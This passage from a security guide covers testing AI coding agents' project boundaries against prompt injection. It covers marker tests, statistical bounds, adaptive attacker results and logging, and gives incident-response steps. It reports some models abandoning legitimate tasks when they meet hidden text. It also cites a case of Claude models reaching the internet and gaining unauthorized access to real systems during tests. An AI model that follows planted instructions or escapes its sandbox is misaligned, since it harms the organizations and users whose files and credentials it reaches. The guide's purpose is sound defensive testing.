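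The team should therefore also test the boundary without a model. A script run inside each project's session tries to open a file in each of the other projects and to fetch one with the session's token. Fixed rules produce the same result every time, so one attempt per route is enough, and the team can repeat the check after every update.

The third result matters because a model can resist an attack by abandoning the whole task. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a replay of 43 real attacks that used hidden text on GitHub. Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet in 16, which stopped the legitimate task along with the attack. Some of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so a team also needs control runs without a marker.

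Another set of control runs should use the same disposable machine with the boundary turned off. If the agent never creates the marker in these runs, the planted text is too weak to test the boundary.

A script that looks for the marker is also more consistent than a model that reads transcripts. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, a language model judged 19.6% of attack runs compromised, while a rule-based check of the same benchmark found 15.4%.

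### What no success in 90 runs proves

Suppose the marker never appears. If each run has the same chance *p* of a crossing and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 90 runs is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a convenient approximation. The real rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 3.3%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 21 attempts. The September campaign against GitHub repositories included 83 malicious posts, and with that many attempts the chance is 94%.

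The bound is much weaker for any single route, because each has only a few of the runs:

| What the team wants to know about | Runs with no success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All routes and places together | 90 | 3.3% |
| parser to deploy, from any place | 15 | 18% |
| parser to deploy, from an issue | 3 | 63% |

It takes 299 runs without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Extra runs should therefore go to the routes that start in parser, where strangers can write, rather than being spread evenly over all six pairs.

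Repeats of one test are also not fully independent. If the three repeats in each place always had the same outcome, the 90 runs would count as only 30 independent runs, and the bound would be 9.5%.

Repeated attack attempts can be far from independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the simple formula for independent attempts predicts. It also teaches a tester less, so a tester learns more from running three different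 versions of the marker text than from running one version three times.

If the marker appears even once, the team should find and close the open route before calculating any rates, then run the whole test again.

### Why fixed texts understate the risk

A team reuses the same marker texts in every run, but an attacker can rewrite a failed text and try again. Attacks with fixed texts had largely stopped working on new models by mid-2025, according to the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2025, other researchers tested twelve defenses with attacks that adapted to each one, and raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

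Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker out of 16 agents, which worked in teams, saw how the target responded to each planted text, and shared notes and their best results. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the planted text contained a request for a health record entry.

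The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt:

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

A test of Gemini 4 Argon that used only the weaker attacker would have found no successful attacks. The columns show the same model and differ only in the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

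These conditions favored the attacker because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the attacking agents got feedback after every attempt. A stranger who opens issues in parser usually sees only what the agent posts in public. That can still be enough to refine an attack, as when Levi reworded the GitLost issue until one version worked.

The harmless goals also make the marker test a more direct measure of whether a model follows planted text. A model may refuse to upload a password because the action is dangerous, without detecting that the instruction came from the wrong place. A request for an empty file gives it no such reason to refuse.

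### What current models resist by themselves

People still cite AgentDojo, but it dates from 2024, and its fixed attacks no longer distinguish strong models from each other. They also still cite AIShellJack, which found that attacks on coding editors succeed up to 84% of the time and which Bouras and colleagues mention as background. That study tested earlier products, so its figure is not a sound estimate of the risk from a current one.

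Their replacements include public contests and attackers that adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The security company Gray Swan turns the attacks that work on many models into a benchmark and updates it after new contests.

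Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the model 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% in coding. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

The same document also covers attackers trained directly on the test scenarios, with much worse results. Gray Swan ran two versions of its attacking program, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, were off in one set of runs and on in the other. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success:

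| Model, with thinking on | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 | 2.1%, 18 | 56.9%, 38 | 12.8%, 36 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 | 0.4%, 11 | 90.9%, 40 | 18.2%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 0.1%, 5 | 19.5%, 36 | 15.8%, 35 |

Against Opus 5 with probes, the stronger attacker eventually succeeded in every scenario. In February, VentureBeat reported that an attack on the older Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. The tests differ in more than the attacker, so these results don't show that newer models are worse. But a company that relaxed its permissions because of the February result would have been relying on the limits of one attacking program.

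Anthropic calls the stronger test a stress test and says it doesn't represent expected threats. Real attackers rarely know the exact deployment in advance, and repeated attempts may expose them.

A filter for cybersecurity misuse passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly. A developer who chooses a model for its resistance to attacks may therefore get a less resistant one for part of a session, with access to the same files and tokens.

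Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Attacks found in real repositories are much cruder than Shade's. Four of the five models tested on the 43 hidden-text attacks never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, carried one out in about one case in five. Companies tend to choose small models for agents that read every new issue, and strangers can write those issues. Removing hidden comments before the model read the text stopped all of these attacks, but it also removed legitimate hidden instructions, such as those in issue templates.

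### Do better models make the boundaries unnecessary?

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes an optimistic claim by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that with Opus 5, probes and auto mode together, "the success rate for prompt injection attacks drops to ~0".

Anthropic's browser tests support this. With auto mode on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate against Opus 5 would be about 0.3%. However, red-teamers developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. The published coding results for the stronger attacker include probes but not auto mode, so they neither confirm nor refute Cherny's figure for coding.

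Cherny's claim is also about a model with two safeguards around it. One of them sits outside the model and blocks tool calls, so the claim only weakly supports relying on the model alone.

Newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. The contest's organizers found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards got worse at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

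Attackers benefit from better models too. Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant target in the DeepMind tests and the most effective attacker. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenses should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model.

Even a model that never followed planted text could still run a repository's malicious code when asked to run the tests, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

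The answer to the dispute therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much damage one success would do. For notes shared between two private projects with the same few contributors, a resistant model with probes may be enough. That combination is not enough between parser and deploy, because anyone can keep opening issues and one success could change production. Leaving deploy out of the sandbox also has almost no downside on a task that doesn't need it.

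### Logs that show a crossing

The basic sign of a crossing is a mismatch between the session's project and the project it acted on. Many logs record only a command and a relative path, which isn't enough to detect one. The harness should write both full names in every entry:

```json
{
  "session": "s-418",
  "session_project": "acme/parser",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "target_project": "acme/billing",
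  "target": "rates.py",
  "decision": "refused",
  "outside_text_read": ["acme/parser issue 212"]
}
```

A search for entries where the two projects differ then finds every recorded crossing, including refused ones. The investigator can use the last field to find the text that may have caused each crossing.

No single log covers all the routes:

| Log | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
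| Tool calls in the harness | A file tool or MCP tool aimed at another project | Files that a script opens while it runs |
| Refusals by the sandbox | A command that tried to open another project's folder | Reads that the sandbox allows |
| Network proxy | An unexpected host, or an unusually large upload | Which repository a request to GitHub concerned, unless the proxy decrypts it |
| Token use at the code host | A token for parser asking for billing | Nothing useful, if all projects share the developer's token |
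| Changes to settings and memory | Which session wrote a note that another one loaded | Text that was there before logging began |

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps several of these records. Its firewall logs network activity, and the workflow stores the agent's proposed actions, its code changes and the original prompt as separate files. An investigator can compare what the owner asked for with what the agent tried to publish.

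Logs must be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. A refused request should trigger an immediate alert, because a blocked attempt to read the billing project from the parser project may be the first sign of a planted instruction, and the attacker's next attempt may use a route that nobody blocked.

Full transcripts are also worth keeping, since a team may not know what to search for until later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review of stored transcripts that the company began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. Transcripts can contain private code, so they should stay under the access rules of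 the project they came from.

### Responding to a crossing

Suppose the log shows that a parser session read `rates.py` in billing and then contacted an unfamiliar host. The order of the response steps matters because an attacker may still be using the session or its tokens while the team investigates.

To stop the session, the developer should cut its network connection, then stop the agent, its sub-agents and any commands still running in the background. The developer should also pause scheduled workflows that use the same settings. The machine's disk and the transcript are evidence, so the developer should copy both before deleting a temporary virtual machine. The developer should not ask the agent to explain its actions or clean up, because the planted text is still in its context.

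The team should revoke every credential the agent's session could read, whether or not the log shows the agent using it, because a copied token still works after the session ends. The team should also delete any SSH keys created with those tokens.

**List every project it could reach.** The list should follow from the permissions in force at the time:

- folders that the sandbox allowed the session to read or write
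- repositories that its tokens covered
- projects that its MCP servers could open
- projects that load the same notes, settings or caches
- workflows that its pushes or labels could have started

The team can use the logs to shorten this list only where they cover the route in question. If the token also covered deploy and the proxy recorded only encrypted traffic to GitHub, the team should assume that the attacker has the production settings and replace any passwords in them.

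**Persistent settings and memory need to be inspected.** Nobody should start another agent session in any project on the list until this is finished. The files to check include instruction files, skills, hooks, MCP server lists, saved notes, caches and git's configuration, both in the developer's home folder and in each project. Saved memory can be as exposed as the rule files in a workspace. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the workspace could change one agent's memory, but couldn't reach the memory of two others, which was stored outside the workspace.

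A person should use an ordinary text editor to compare these files with a copy from before the session. Restoring the old copy is safer than deleting only the suspicious lines. If a later session has already loaded a changed file, the team has to treat that session as compromised too and repeat the earlier steps for it.

The review of the session's commits should start from the moment the session first read the planted text, which may be long before the crossing appears in the log. It should cover branches, tags, pull requests, comments and published packages in every project on the list. Whoever makes a commit can set the author's name on it, so the reviewer should rely on the code host's record of which token pushed it. If billing has already adopted a new version of parser, billing's builds have run that code and need checking too.

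A refused attempt needs a shorter response. The developer should stop the session and find the text that caused the attempt, but can keep the existing tokens if the logs cover every other route the session had.

In both cases, the team should remove the planted text from the project and add its path to the marker test, replacing the original request with a harmless one. Agents can resume work on the affected projects once the boundary blocks that request.
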